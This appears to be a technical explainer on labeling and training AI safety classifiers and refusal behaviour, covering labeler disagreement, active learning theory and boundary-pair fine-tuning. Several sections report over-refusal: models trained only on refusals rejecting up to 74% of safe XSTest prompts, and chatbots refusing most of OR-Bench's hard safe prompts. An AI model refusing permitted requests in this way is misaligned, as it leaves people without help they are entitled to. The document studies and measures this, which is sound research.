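Labelers can also point out gaps in the rules. In *AEGIS2.0*, a paper on Nvidia's safety dataset of the same name, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) let labelers choose "Other" and describe a harm that no category covered. The team later sorted these descriptions into nine new categories, including malware and fraud.

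### Adding context

Context helps when labelers lack a fact that the rule depends on. CASE-Bench, a test set described in *Useless but Safe?* (2026), gives each of 450 requests one context that makes it safe and another that makes it unsafe. For each combination, 21 people judged whether the request was safe. Context didn't significantly change their judgments in three of the 45 categories, including evading the police and promoting social stereotypes. In a fourth, crimes involving children, they labeled every request unsafe in both contexts. Adding context wouldn't settle disputes in those categories.

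The classifier must also receive the added context when it is deployed. If labelers give two identical requests for campaign leaflets different labels because they know what each leaflet is for, a classifier that receives only the requests gets contradictory labels and can't learn the difference. The team should then give the classifier the missing information or write a rule that doesn't depend on that information.

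### Using graded scales and keeping the votes

A graded scale lets labelers record that a case is mildly bad without deciding whether it crosses the line. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies on five-point scales. They then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings. Training on all five points reduced the toxicity of the models' replies by 0.242 on average, compared with 0.198 when the ratings were only yes or no. The reduction was 22% larger with the five-point scale, but the comparison favors that scale because the yes-or-no version left out every neutral rating and so had less data.

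The same team compared ways of combining ratings when people disagreed:

| What the models learned from | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority vote, but averaging the ratings did nearly as well, so preserving the degree of harm may account for much of the benefit. Keeping only the replies that raters agreed on did badly, at least partly because it discarded most of the data, since raters disagreed on about 85% of replies.

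These results are consistent with the HateXplain study, in which vote shares didn't improve accuracy. Muhumuza and colleagues measured how often a classifier matched the majority label, while Ali and colleagues measured how toxic a model's own replies were. A team can therefore reasonably keep the votes on disputed cases, but shouldn't expect them to help a classifier predict the majority label.

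A team that uses a graded scale still has to choose a cutoff. Ghosh and colleagues let labelers mark ambiguous cases "Needs Caution", which is much like Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label. The company that deploys the filter decides whether to block those cases.

### Asking experts

Experts can settle a dispute that depends on specialist knowledge, such as whether a quantity of a drug is dangerous, but they may be no help when it depends on professional judgment. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same criteria to rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum.

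The three psychiatrists in the study disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, the topics where a wrong answer could do the most harm. Some consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described three approaches: putting safety first, focusing on keeping the person engaged, and giving weight to culture. An average of their ratings may describe a reply that none of them would endorse. The study is small, but it shows that expertise and a shared rubric don't guarantee agreement. If experts still differ after discussing a case, someone with authority over the policy has to decide.

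### Agile Deliberation

Sometimes the person who owns the policy doesn't yet know where the line should go. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, built a system that shows such a person borderline images until the definition becomes clear. With "healthy food" as the concept, it works as follows:

1. A language model suggests narrower concepts, such as fresh fruit or processed snacks. The user looks at example images and decides which ones count.
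2. The model searches for images that the definition doesn't settle, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise, and shows a small batch that all raise the same question.
3. The user labels the images, and explains any label that differs from the classifier's answer.
4. The model drafts several new definitions. The system keeps the one that best reproduces all the user's labels so far, and the user can edit it.
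5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4. The definition also serves as the classifier's instructions, so both change together.

Nine people each took part in two 90-minute sessions, one with this system and one in which they searched for borderline images and edited the definition themselves. The two concepts were healthy food and "paid to play", meaning clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. At the end of each session, participants labeled 200 new images, which the researchers used to compare the final classifier with one that had only the original short description:

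| Concept and method | F1 before | F1 after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Paid to play, manual | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Healthy food, manual | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Agile Deliberation also scored 6 to 8 F1 points higher than a fully automated method, which refined the definition without asking the user. The comparison with manual work is less certain because no participant used both methods on the same concept, and the manual group for healthy food started at 0.82, which left little room to improve.

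The gains came from fewer false alarms, while recall fell. For "paid to play", the share of unwanted images that the classifier missed rose from 20% to 37%, which would be a serious drawback in a safety filter. The scores also only measure how well each classifier matches its own user. Nine users could end up with clear definitions that contradict one another, so the method can't settle a dispute between people.

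### Whether to impose a single line

The arguments for a single line are consistency and accountability. If the line depends on which labelers saw similar cases, two users with the same request may get different answers, and neither can find out why. He et al. compare this to vague laws, which American courts can strike down because people can't tell what the law requires and officials can enforce it arbitrarily. People can also ask the author of a written line to justify or change it.

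Using a single line for everyone can exclude the judgments of people who have good reason to disagree. Oesterling and colleagues compared the rules of demographic groups with those of the overall majority and found that most groups had rules that flagged conversations the group considered unsafe but the majority had called safe. Muhumuza and colleagues add that the people a hateful post targets are often a minority of its labelers, so the majority can outvote those who best understand the harm. They recommend recruiting labelers from the targeted communities, but warn that this exposes them to more abuse and requires fair pay, informed consent and mental health support.

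The choice of labelers affects how a model behaves. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic replies than models trained on men's, a difference of 0.035. The difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was more than twice as large (0.084).

Oesterling and colleagues suggest including minority views by adding each group's rules to the majority's. But the added rules can only make a case count as unsafe, so every addition risks more false refusals. If five groups each object to a different 2% of harmless requests, the combined system refuses 10% of them.

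A system has to allow or refuse each request, so it will draw a line even if nobody has chosen one. It is better for a named person or group to choose that line and publish the reasons. The team can still store every vote beside the official label, along with any background information labelers agree to share. If most of the people a rule is meant to protect voted against the official label, that is a strong reason to reconsider the label.

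## How much of the labeling budget to spend near the boundary

Once labelers can apply the policy, the team has to choose which cases to label. If it chooses at random, most labels go to easy cases. Active learning instead uses the labels collected so far to pick the next cases, usually ones near the current boundary. This can save nearly all of the labels or none of them, depending on how noisy the labels near the boundary are and how many labels the team already has.

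### A threshold on a line

Suppose that whether a request is acceptable depends only on how narrowly it targets a person, scored from 0 to 1, and that requests are spread evenly over that range. Every request above some unknown score is unacceptable, and labelers never make mistakes.

If the team labels n random requests, the true threshold must lie between the highest acceptable one and the lowest unacceptable one. Setting the classifier's threshold midway between them gives an average error of about 1/(2n), so reaching error ε takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε. With binary search, the team instead labels the request in the middle of the scale, discards the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeats on the other half. Each label halves the remaining interval, so the number of labels needed grows only like log(1/ε).

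| Error | Random labels needed on average | Labels needed by binary search |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 9 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 13 |

Binary search only works if the labels are right. If the first one is wrong, the search discards the half that contains the threshold and never goes back to it. The team could collect several votes on each request, but the search soon reaches requests on which labelers disagree, and those need more votes. If 90% of labelers agree, three votes are enough for the majority to match the more common opinion 95% of the time. If 70% agree, it takes about 15 votes, and if only 55% agree, it takes about 270.

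Researchers have adapted binary search to several kinds of noise. But *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2014) notes that when nothing is known about the noise, such methods may never find the best classifier, however many labels they get. The paper's method keeps a set of boundaries that could still be the best. It predicts a label where these candidates largely agree, abstains elsewhere, and requests labels only where it abstains.

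This saves labels because the error rate inside a small region can be higher without adding much to the overall rate. If the learner abstains on 10% of requests, a 10% error rate on those requests adds only 1% to the overall rate. Without noise, the number of labels that random labeling needs is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the target error rate, so a target of 10% takes about a tenth as many labels as a target of 1%.

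Random labeling also requires more labels when there is noise. Zhang and Chaudhuri put the number at roughly d(ν + ε)/ε², where d measures how flexible the set of candidate boundaries is, ν is the error rate of the best boundary, and ε is the excess error the team will accept. With ε at 1%, this comes to 100d labels if the best boundary makes no errors and 600d if it errs on 5% of requests.

### The saving when labels are noisy

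The Tsybakov condition, which limits the share of doubtful requests, makes it possible to calculate the saving. Its exponent β is large when few requests have a label probability near one half. Papers on active learning usually write the condition with another exponent, κ. If a classifier disagrees with the ideal one on a share p of requests, its excess error must be at least a constant times p^κ. The two exponents are related by

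κ = 1 + 1/β

When β = 1, κ is 2, so if the constant is 1, a classifier that disagrees with the ideal one on 10% of requests has an excess error of at least 1%. Under the Massart condition, where no request is truly doubtful, κ is 1 and the excess error is at least proportional to the disagreement.

The rate for random labels comes from the earlier argument that the sampling error in comparing two boundaries is about √(p/n). Setting this equal to ε gives n = p/ε². Since p is at most about ε^(1/κ), the learner needs at most about ε^(1/κ−2) labels.

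If all n labels instead go to the region where the two boundaries disagree, the estimated error rate inside it has a sampling error of about 1/√n. The region holds only a share p of requests, so it contributes a sampling error of about p/√n to the overall error rate. Setting this equal to ε gives n = p²/ε², which is ε^(2/κ−2) when p = ε^(1/κ).

With κ = 2 and ε = 0.01, p is 0.1, and the team needs either 1,000 random labels or 100 labels near the boundary. In general, labeling near the boundary cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of 1/p, so active learning saves the most when good classifiers disagree on few requests.

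| β | κ | Random labels for ε = 0.01 | Labels near the boundary | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | unlimited | 10,000 | 10,000 | none |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 times |
| 3 | 4/3 | 316 | 10 | 32 times |
| Massart condition | 1 | 100 | a logarithmic number | up to about 100 times |

These figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the number of features. Both counts are multiplied by the number of features, so with 1,000 features, counts of 1,000 and 100 labels become 1,000,000 and 100,000. The table is therefore a guide to the relative saving, not the size of the budget.

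The argument also depends on the team knowing where the region is. Wang and Singh (2016), in *Noise-adaptive Margin-based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition*, show how a learner can find it without knowing the noise level. Their algorithm divides the labels equally among several rounds. In the first round, it labels any request that arrives. In each later round, it labels only requests within a certain distance of its current boundary and searches for a better boundary only within a certain angle of the current one. Both limits shrink by a fixed factor each round. With 1,024 labels, the algorithm runs five rounds of about 205 labels each.

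The noise may eventually make the algorithm shrink its search so far that it excludes the ideal boundary. But by then the allowed angle is so small that the remaining rounds can't move the learned boundary much. If the limits shrink to 40% of their size each round, the later rounds together add at most two thirds of the error bound at that point.

Wang and Singh also prove that no active learner can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors, even if it can invent its own requests and have them labeled. Writing artificial borderline cases may be convenient, but the learner still needs extra labels to overcome noise. Their algorithm's guarantee covers only linear boundaries through the origin and requests spread out in a regular way, such as evenly over a ball. In each round the algorithm must also find the boundary with the fewest errors, which can take far too long when there are many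 features.

### Uncertainty sampling and the final error rate

Most teams use a simpler method, uncertainty sampling. They label a random seed set, train a classifier, label the case whose predicted label is least certain, retrain, and repeat. The results vary widely, and *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) explains much of the variation for logistic regression.

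Logistic regression is a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability q that a request is unacceptable. Fisher information measures how much a label is expected to reveal about the classifier's weights. For one request, it is proportional to q(1 − q) and also depends on the request's features. The product q(1 − q) peaks at 0.25 at the boundary, where q is one half. At q = 0.99 it is 0.0099, so a label there provides about a twenty-fifth as much information, before accounting for the features. A request at the boundary is equally likely to get either label, but a small shift of the boundary changes that probability more than it does for any other request.

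The saving from uncertainty sampling is then about 0.25 divided by the average of q(1 − q) over random requests. That average depends on the error rate. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, it errs on a request with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. The product q(1 − q) is this smaller number multiplied by the larger one, which lies between one half and 1. The average product is therefore between half the error rate and the whole of it. With Err as the error rate of the best classifier of this kind,

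1/(4·Err) < saving < 1/(2·Err)

| Err | Labels saved |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1 to 2 times |
| 10% | 2.5 to 5 times |
| 5% | 5 to 10 times |
| 1% | 25 to 50 times |

Err is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, so it includes disagreement among labelers and errors caused by missing features. If Err is high, many requests are doubtful, and a random sample already contains plenty of them. If Err is low, most labels in a random sample go to requests the classifier is already sure about.

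Mussmann and Liang illustrate this with two artificial datasets, each made of two round clusters of cases. When the clusters overlap so much that even the best classifier errs on about 21% of cases, random sampling needs less than 1.1 times as many labels as uncertainty sampling to reach the same accuracy. When the clusters are well separated and the best classifier errs on about 1.1% of cases, random sampling needs more than 5 times as many, with about 200 chosen labels matching 1,000 random ones. The formula gives higher ratios (1.2 to 2.4 and 23 to 47, respectively), but it describes the limit as the number of labels grows.

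They also tested the method on 21 real datasets, from fields such as medicine, ecology and physics. Each run began with labels for 100 randomly chosen examples and ended with 1,000 labels. The saving in labels had a correlation of 0.79 with 1/Err, and it was at least a factor of 3 whenever the final error was below 10%. (The paper also calls 0.79 an R², which would make the correlation 0.89.) They cite similar results for neural networks that classify images, where the method needed a sixth as many labels at 1% error, half as many at 10%, and no fewer at 35%.

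The proof covers a simplified method that picks all its borderline cases after one round of random labels, without retraining in between. It also assumes that:

- the pool of unlabeled cases is much larger than the number of labels
- some cases lie arbitrarily close to the boundary
- the best classifier's probabilities are accurate
- borderline cases are as varied as the others.

The last assumption often fails in moderation, where many borderline posts are copies of one another. A more general version of the lower limit is s/(4·Err), where s falls below 1 if borderline cases vary less than the rest. If they vary only a fifth as much in some direction, s is at most 0.2. With an Err of 5%, the guaranteed saving then drops from a factor of 5 to at most 1, so no saving is guaranteed.

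A low error rate can also mislead when violations are rare. If 1% of posts break the rules, a filter that allows everything has an error rate of 1%, and the formula would predict at least a 25-fold saving. But this filter has learned nothing, so the cases it ranks as most doubtful may not be borderline. Mussmann and Liang dropped 11 datasets because logistic regression beat always giving the same answer by less than one percentage point. A team should make the same comparison before relying on the formula.

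They advise labeling at random until the test error falls below about 10%, then switching to borderline cases. If the error won't fall that far, the team should check whether labelers disagree about the rule, because more labels near the boundary won't resolve such a disagreement.

### When easy examples are more useful

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied the related question of which examples from a large set to train on. They found that the hardest examples are best when data are plentiful and the easiest are best when data are scarce. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary runs, which a learner with few examples needs to know before it can use hard ones to find the exact position.

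In one study, a perceptron learns from examples labeled by another perceptron, called the teacher. A third perceptron, the probe, trains briefly and then ranks the examples by margin, where a smaller margin means a harder example. If the probe's ranking is perfect and the learner keeps a smaller share of the pool as the pool grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. With random examples, the error falls only in inverse proportion to their number. For both the perceptron and a neural network trained on small photographs, the best examples to keep changed from easy to hard as the dataset grew.

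In practice, the probe's boundary is slightly wrong, so the examples it ranks as hardest may not be close to the true boundary. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees off, it gets about 5.6% of cases wrong, and the learner gains nothing by keeping less than 24% of the examples, even with unlimited data. If it is 20 degrees off, the limit is 46%. A team with a rough early classifier should therefore sample from a wide band around its boundary and narrow the band as the classifier improves.

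In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) calculates exactly which examples are best to train on in a similar setting. There are P examples, each described by N numbers. When P is much larger than N, the error shrinks like 1/√P if the learner trains on all the examples, and like 1/P if it trains only on about 2N hard ones. With N = 40 and P = 4,000, the formulas give an error of about 2.4% for the full set and 0.23% for the best 80 examples.

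The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.
- A linear boundary determines every label, with no noise.
- The learner minimizes squared loss, the squared difference between its score and a label of +1 or −1.
- Whoever selects the examples already knows the true boundary.

The last assumption is circular for a team still looking for the boundary. Dohmatob makes it to simplify the result and notes that a more involved analysis could drop it. Squared loss also exaggerates the benefit of selection, because it makes training on everything so slow. The perceptron that Sorscher and colleagues studied reaches a rate of 1/P on random examples.

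Dohmatob also finds that the best 2N examples form a thin band on each side of the boundary, leaving out the very hardest examples, which lie closest to it. With P = 100N, each band is about 0.025 wide and several times that far from the boundary, on a scale where the typical distance from the boundary is 1. Taking the very hardest examples instead raises the error by about 15%.

Squared loss explains this too. It pushes every unacceptable example toward a score of exactly +1 and every acceptable one toward −1. A linear classifier can reach these targets for all examples at the same distance from the boundary, but an example on the boundary always scores zero. Under logistic regression, however, labels at the boundary are the most informative. Teams may still have reason to skip the very closest cases, because real labels there are often disputed. Dohmatob's classification result has no label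 noise, so it doesn't test this.

When there are far fewer examples (P) than features (N), the best choice reverses. A selector that knows the true boundary should keep the easiest 54% of examples. If the selector's boundary is far enough from the true one, the learner should use all the examples. Selection helps little here. With 100 examples and 10,000 features, the formulas give an error of 47.1% with selection and 47.5% without it, both close to guessing.

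A team that trains a linear classifier on a language model's internal features may have several thousand features but only a few hundred labels. By this theory, it should not begin with the hardest cases. Pretraining may reduce the number of labels needed before hard cases become the better choice, since a pretrained model already separates many of the easy ones. Sorscher and colleagues found that a pretrained image model fine-tuned on a selected 10% of a dataset did as well as one fine-tuned on all of it.

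### Google's experiment with ad policies

Google's ads team applied boundary labeling to policy enforcement. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a method for training language models to recognize ads that break a rule, such as a ban on clickbait:

1. A language model labels a large number of ads from a written description of the rule. In live traffic, under 1% are clickbait.
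2. Software groups similar ads into clusters, separately for those labeled "clickbait" and those labeled "benign".
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the software finds pairs of ads that are closest to each other but have different labels. If there are too many for the experts to review, it favors pairs that cover more of the range of ads.
4. Experts label these ads. Half of the purpose is testing, so a random part of their labels goes to measuring the model and the rest to fine-tuning it.
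5. The improved model labels the ads again, and the process repeats until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The clusters keep the experts from spending all their time on one kind of ad. The model assigns the labels that define each pair, so experts may well decide that both ads belong in the same class.

The team tried two rules, one easier to apply than the other, and two sizes of Gemini Nano, a small Google model. For comparison, it fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. The new method used 250 expert-labeled ads for the harder rule and 400 to 450 for the easier one (the post gives both figures). The scores are kappas for agreement with the experts:

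| Model and rule | 100,000 crowd labels | 250–450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier rule | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder rule | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier rule | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder rule | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65%. The smaller one performed the same with far fewer labels. No model came close to the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.81 for the easier rule and 0.78 for the harder one. The experiment used 220 to 400 times less data. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger production models, for which the post gives no scores.

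The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from choosing borderline ads, because the quality of the labels changed at the same time. The crowdworkers' labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of only 0.59 on the easier rule and 0.41 on the harder one. The share of violations also rose from about 5% to about 40%. To separate these effects, Google would have needed to train one model on a few hundred random ads with expert labels, and another on the selected ads with crowd labels.

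The tests also used ads that the method had selected, so the scores measure performance on confusing cases rather than ordinary traffic. The tests were small too, and with about 150 ads for the harder rule, chance alone can move kappa by roughly 0.15 in either direction, which is as large as the gain on that rule.

Krause and Chang report that, in their work, the method reliably beats crowd labels only if the labelers' kappa is above 0.8. The theory would suggest this, since noise makes labels near the boundary less valuable. Labels this consistent are expensive. For the easier rule, pairs of experts rated about 650 ads, including the test set, for a total of about 1,300 judgments. If one expert judgment cost as much as 20 crowd labels, the total would equal the cost of about 26,000 crowd labels, which is still about a quarter of the cost of the original set.

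### A procedure for spending the budget

Suppose a team can afford 2,000 labels. A reasonable plan is:

1. Label 500 random cases as a test set, and never train on them.
2. Label another 300 random cases as a seed set, and train the first classifier.
3. Check the test error. If it is above about 10%, or no better than always giving the same answer, keep labeling at random and look into why labelers disagree.
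4. Otherwise, label 200 cases per round for up to six rounds. Choose 160 near the boundary and 40 at random, and retrain after each round.
5. Stop early if the classifier agrees with the labelers as well as they agree with each other, or if two rounds in a row bring no improvement.

This plan spends 960 labels, or 48% of the budget, near the boundary. The exact numbers are a judgment call, but including random labels loses little efficiency. In Mussmann and Liang's analysis, the information from random and borderline labels is additive. If a borderline label is worth five random ones, the average label is worth 5 random ones in a round with no random labels, 4.2 in a round with 20% random labels, and 3 in an even split. Under the same assumption, the plan's 1,500 training labels are worth about 5,340 random ones.

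The random labels in each round can also catch errors the learner makes with high confidence, which sampling near the boundary misses, and they show whether traffic has changed since the seed set was collected.

A test set of 500 cases is only a rough guide to when to stop labeling, because it is too small to reliably distinguish a 5% error rate from a 4% one. The team can also count how many decisions on unlabeled cases change after each retraining, which requires no new labels. If only one in a thousand changes, another round of the same kind will probably achieve little. The team still needs the test set, because a classifier whose decisions have stopped changing can still be wrong.

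If violations make up 1% of traffic, a random test set of 500 contains only about five, so the team should add weighted samples from high-risk groups.

One sign that the boundary rounds are going wrong is that the batches fill up with near-duplicates. When a spam campaign posts the same borderline message 160 times, all the copies get nearly the same score and can fill a whole batch. The team can group similar cases first and label one or two from each group. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents an algorithm that selects data for both usefulness and variety, with a proven guarantee on the result.

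Outliers are harder to deal with. Garbled text or a request in a language the model barely knows can land near the boundary because the model has no basis for a decision. Sorscher and colleagues noticed that the images their methods ranked as hardest looked odd. If labelers often can't tell what a case means, the team should limit how many such cases enter a batch, but not drop them all, since the system may fail most in a rare language.

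Selection can also distort the mix of classes. Sorscher and colleagues found that every ranking method they tested made class imbalance worse, which hurt accuracy until they partly rebalanced the classes. But rebalancing changes the classifier's probabilities. Suppose violations make up 1% of traffic, and the team adds known violations until they make up 40% of the training set. The classifier will then overstate the odds of a violation 66-fold, so a post with a 10% chance of being a violation will be scored at 88%. To correct for this, the team has to divide the odds by 66 or choose the threshold using randomly sampled traffic.

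Before training on each new batch, the team should compare the classifier's errors on the borderline cases with its errors on the random ones. If errors decrease on the borderline cases but increase on the random ones, the classifier is fitting doubtful cases and getting easy ones wrong as a result. The team should then include more random cases in the next round and have someone recheck the latest borderline labels.

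## How to train refusals with pairs of similar requests

Fine-tuning a model only on unacceptable requests matched with refusals makes it refuse more unacceptable requests, but also more acceptable ones, because no example shows it where to stop refusing. Boundary pairs show this by matching each unacceptable request with a similar acceptable one.

### Why harmful examples alone move the boundary

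Suppose again that acceptability depends only on a targeting score from 0 to 1, and that the true line is at 0.6. The unacceptable requests in the training set all score above 0.6, so a model can fit them perfectly by refusing everything above 0.6, everything above 0.3, or every request. Ordinary harmless requests help only a little. If the highest of them scores 0.1, the threshold could still be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. A boundary pair, with an acceptable request at 0.57 and an unacceptable one at 0.63, confines the threshold to the range between those two scores.

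Training also tends to lower the threshold. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the refusal. This loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 1, so training keeps raising the probability of refusal for requests the model already refuses, which also raises it for similar requests.

When a perceptron corrects a missed violation x, it adds x to its weights, which changes the score of any other request x′ by x′·x. The history question about scare tactics is at (−0.5, 1), since it asks for no persuasion but names a narrow group. Correcting the letter to the neighbor, at (1, 1.5), raises the question's score by 1.0. If the training set contains no acceptable examples, nothing brings that score back down.

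Wu, Li and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B while testing EvoRefuse, their method for generating harmless prompts that models refuse. Fine-tuning on safety data alone made the model safer but increased false refusals. Training that included the harmless prompts reduced false refusals with little loss of safety.

### The political-persuasion study

López-Ávila and colleagues measured both effects in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They wanted it to refuse requests for political manipulation and targeted persuasion but still answer other political questions.

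They generated about 40,000 harmful prompts and had Qwen write its own refusals by adding an instruction to refuse. The guard model WildGuard then checked whether each reply was a refusal. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.88%) produced no accepted refusal. Dropping them could remove the hardest examples, so a variant called Escalate retried them with stronger instructions, which left 79 (0.20%) without an accepted refusal.

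After four passes through the Escalate data, with no acceptable requests in the training set, the model had changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of political manipulation requests | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe replies on three general safety benchmarks | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Refusals of safe prompts in XSTest | 2.00% | 74.00% |

The model gave fewer unsafe replies even though the training covered only politics, but much of that gain may come from refusing anything that looks risky. After training, it refused 185 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, up from 5.

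For each harmful prompt, the researchers generated a boundary pair, which is two new prompts on the same subject. The acceptable prompt asks for facts, history or an explanation, while the unacceptable one asks for propaganda, targeted manipulation, incitement or something similar. They aimed for 40% clear violations, 40% borderline ones and 20% a mixture, and they discarded pairs that drifted off topic.

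Each side has its own loss. For unacceptable requests, it is cross-entropy on the refusal. For acceptable requests, it is the forward KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its original behavior. At each word of the reply, it equals

Σ p₀(w) log(p₀(w)/p(w))

where the sum runs over all possible next words w, p₀ is the original model's probability for w, and p is the new model's. Suppose the original model starts its reply with a refusal 2% of the time. If training raises that to 4%, the loss is about 0.006. If training raises it to 50%, the loss is about 0.60, nearly a hundred times as much. This loss therefore resists new false refusals, but it also preserves any that the original model already made.

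The main test of the pairs added only their acceptable halves, 4,986 requests, because the training set already had 32,405 unacceptable ones. The researchers then tested the model on their 1,539 test pairs, which they had made in the same way from an older set of prompts. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Result on 1,539 test pairs | Without acceptable halves | With acceptable halves |
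|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 507 (32.94%) | 64 (4.16%) |
| Correct refusals | 1,414 (91.88%) | 1,350 (87.72%) |
| Missed violations | 125 | 189 |
| All errors | 632 | 253 |

Including the acceptable halves removed 443 false refusals and added 64 missed violations, a ratio of about seven to one. Whether this reduces total harm depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common each kind of request is. If the two kinds of request are equally common and a missed violation does 20 times as much harm as a false refusal, total harm increases. If acceptable requests near the line are ten times as common as unacceptable ones, total harm falls unless a missed violation does more than about 69 times as much harm as a false refusal.

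The researchers repeated the test after 12 passes, with a different refusal set and acceptable halves whose replies WildGuard had checked. They also included a second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | False refusals on pairs | Correct refusals on pairs | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.0% → 4.6% | 90.6% → 87.8% | 13.2% → 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 82.0% → 28.7% | 85.3% → 81.0% | 18.0% → 19.2% |

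The pairs helped near the political boundary but didn't reduce refusals on XSTest. The 74% and the 32.94% come from different training runs, so the study doesn't show that pairs can undo the damage on XSTest. Other data did help. XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when the researchers replaced another model's answers to a set of harmless prompts with Qwen's own. Adding 11,955 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words also lowered the rate.

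López-Ávila and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't isolate causes, because the training sets aren't perfectly matched. For example, the switch to Qwen's own answers also introduced a check that each answer wasn't a refusal. Results also differed between two random seeds, by up to 6.5 percentage points for false refusals on the test pairs and up to 3.1 for correct refusals. The 29-point fall in false refusals is far larger than this variation, but the 4-point loss in correct refusals is not. WildGuard also filtered the training refusals and graded the results, so its mistakes could affect both.

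### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), one of two public test sets with prompts near the boundary, is a small collection of boundary pairs. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, historical events and private details of fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, such as from "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

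In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues blame lexical overfitting, in which the model reacts to words such as "kill" regardless of context. A test by Wu and colleagues supports this explanation. When they replaced words such as "explode" in a harmless cooking request with neutral ones, the model answered.

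Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all tested models on XSTest, according to Bocconi University, where three of its authors worked. The test is now so easy that it no longer separates good models from one another. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused only 2% of the safe prompts before the political training.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the process to get more prompts:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories.
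2. The same model rewrote each one into five prompts that should be harmless but still sound harmful.
3. Three other models voted on whether each new prompt was safe, and a majority decided.

This produced 80,000 prompts. A subset called Hard-1K has about 1,000 that at least three large models refused, and a separate set has 600 harmful prompts. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of Hard-1K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%, the first GPT-4o 7% and Llama 3.1 405B 6%. Across the 32 models tested, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, so most models were safer only because they refused more prompts of both kinds.

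OR-Bench's labels need checking before anyone trains on them. Cui and colleagues estimate that the voting models approve 96% of safe prompts and 16% of harmful ones. If 10% of the prompts are harmful before the vote, 1.8% of those approved are harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be about 1,450 prompts, more than Hard-1K contains in total. Hard-1K consists of prompts that several models refused, so its share of harmful prompts is probably much higher than the full set's.

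OR-Bench prompts also make less closely matched pairs than XSTest's. In one example, a question about killing a person became a request to describe how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The subject changed along with the intent, so a model can tell the two apart without learning where the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests is. A team that trains on either set also needs a different test set.

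### Contrastive refinement

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, try to separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones before the model learns to refuse. They argue that false refusals begin in pretraining, because it leaves the model treating the two kinds of request as similar. In one of their pairs, the harmless request asks what steps to take to eliminate jobs at a company, and the harmful one asks about "terminating people I don't like".

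Their similarity measure is the same kind of spillover as in the perceptron example. Let z(x) be the model's scores for the first word of its reply to x, and let ∇z(x) describe how those scores change when each weight in the model changes. The similarity of two requests is the size of

K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ

divided by the size of K(x′, x′). When K is large, training the model to refuse x also changes its reply to x′. In the perceptron, ∇z(x) is the representation itself, so K(x′, x) is x′·x. For the history question and the letter, the ratio is 1.0/1.25, or 0.8.

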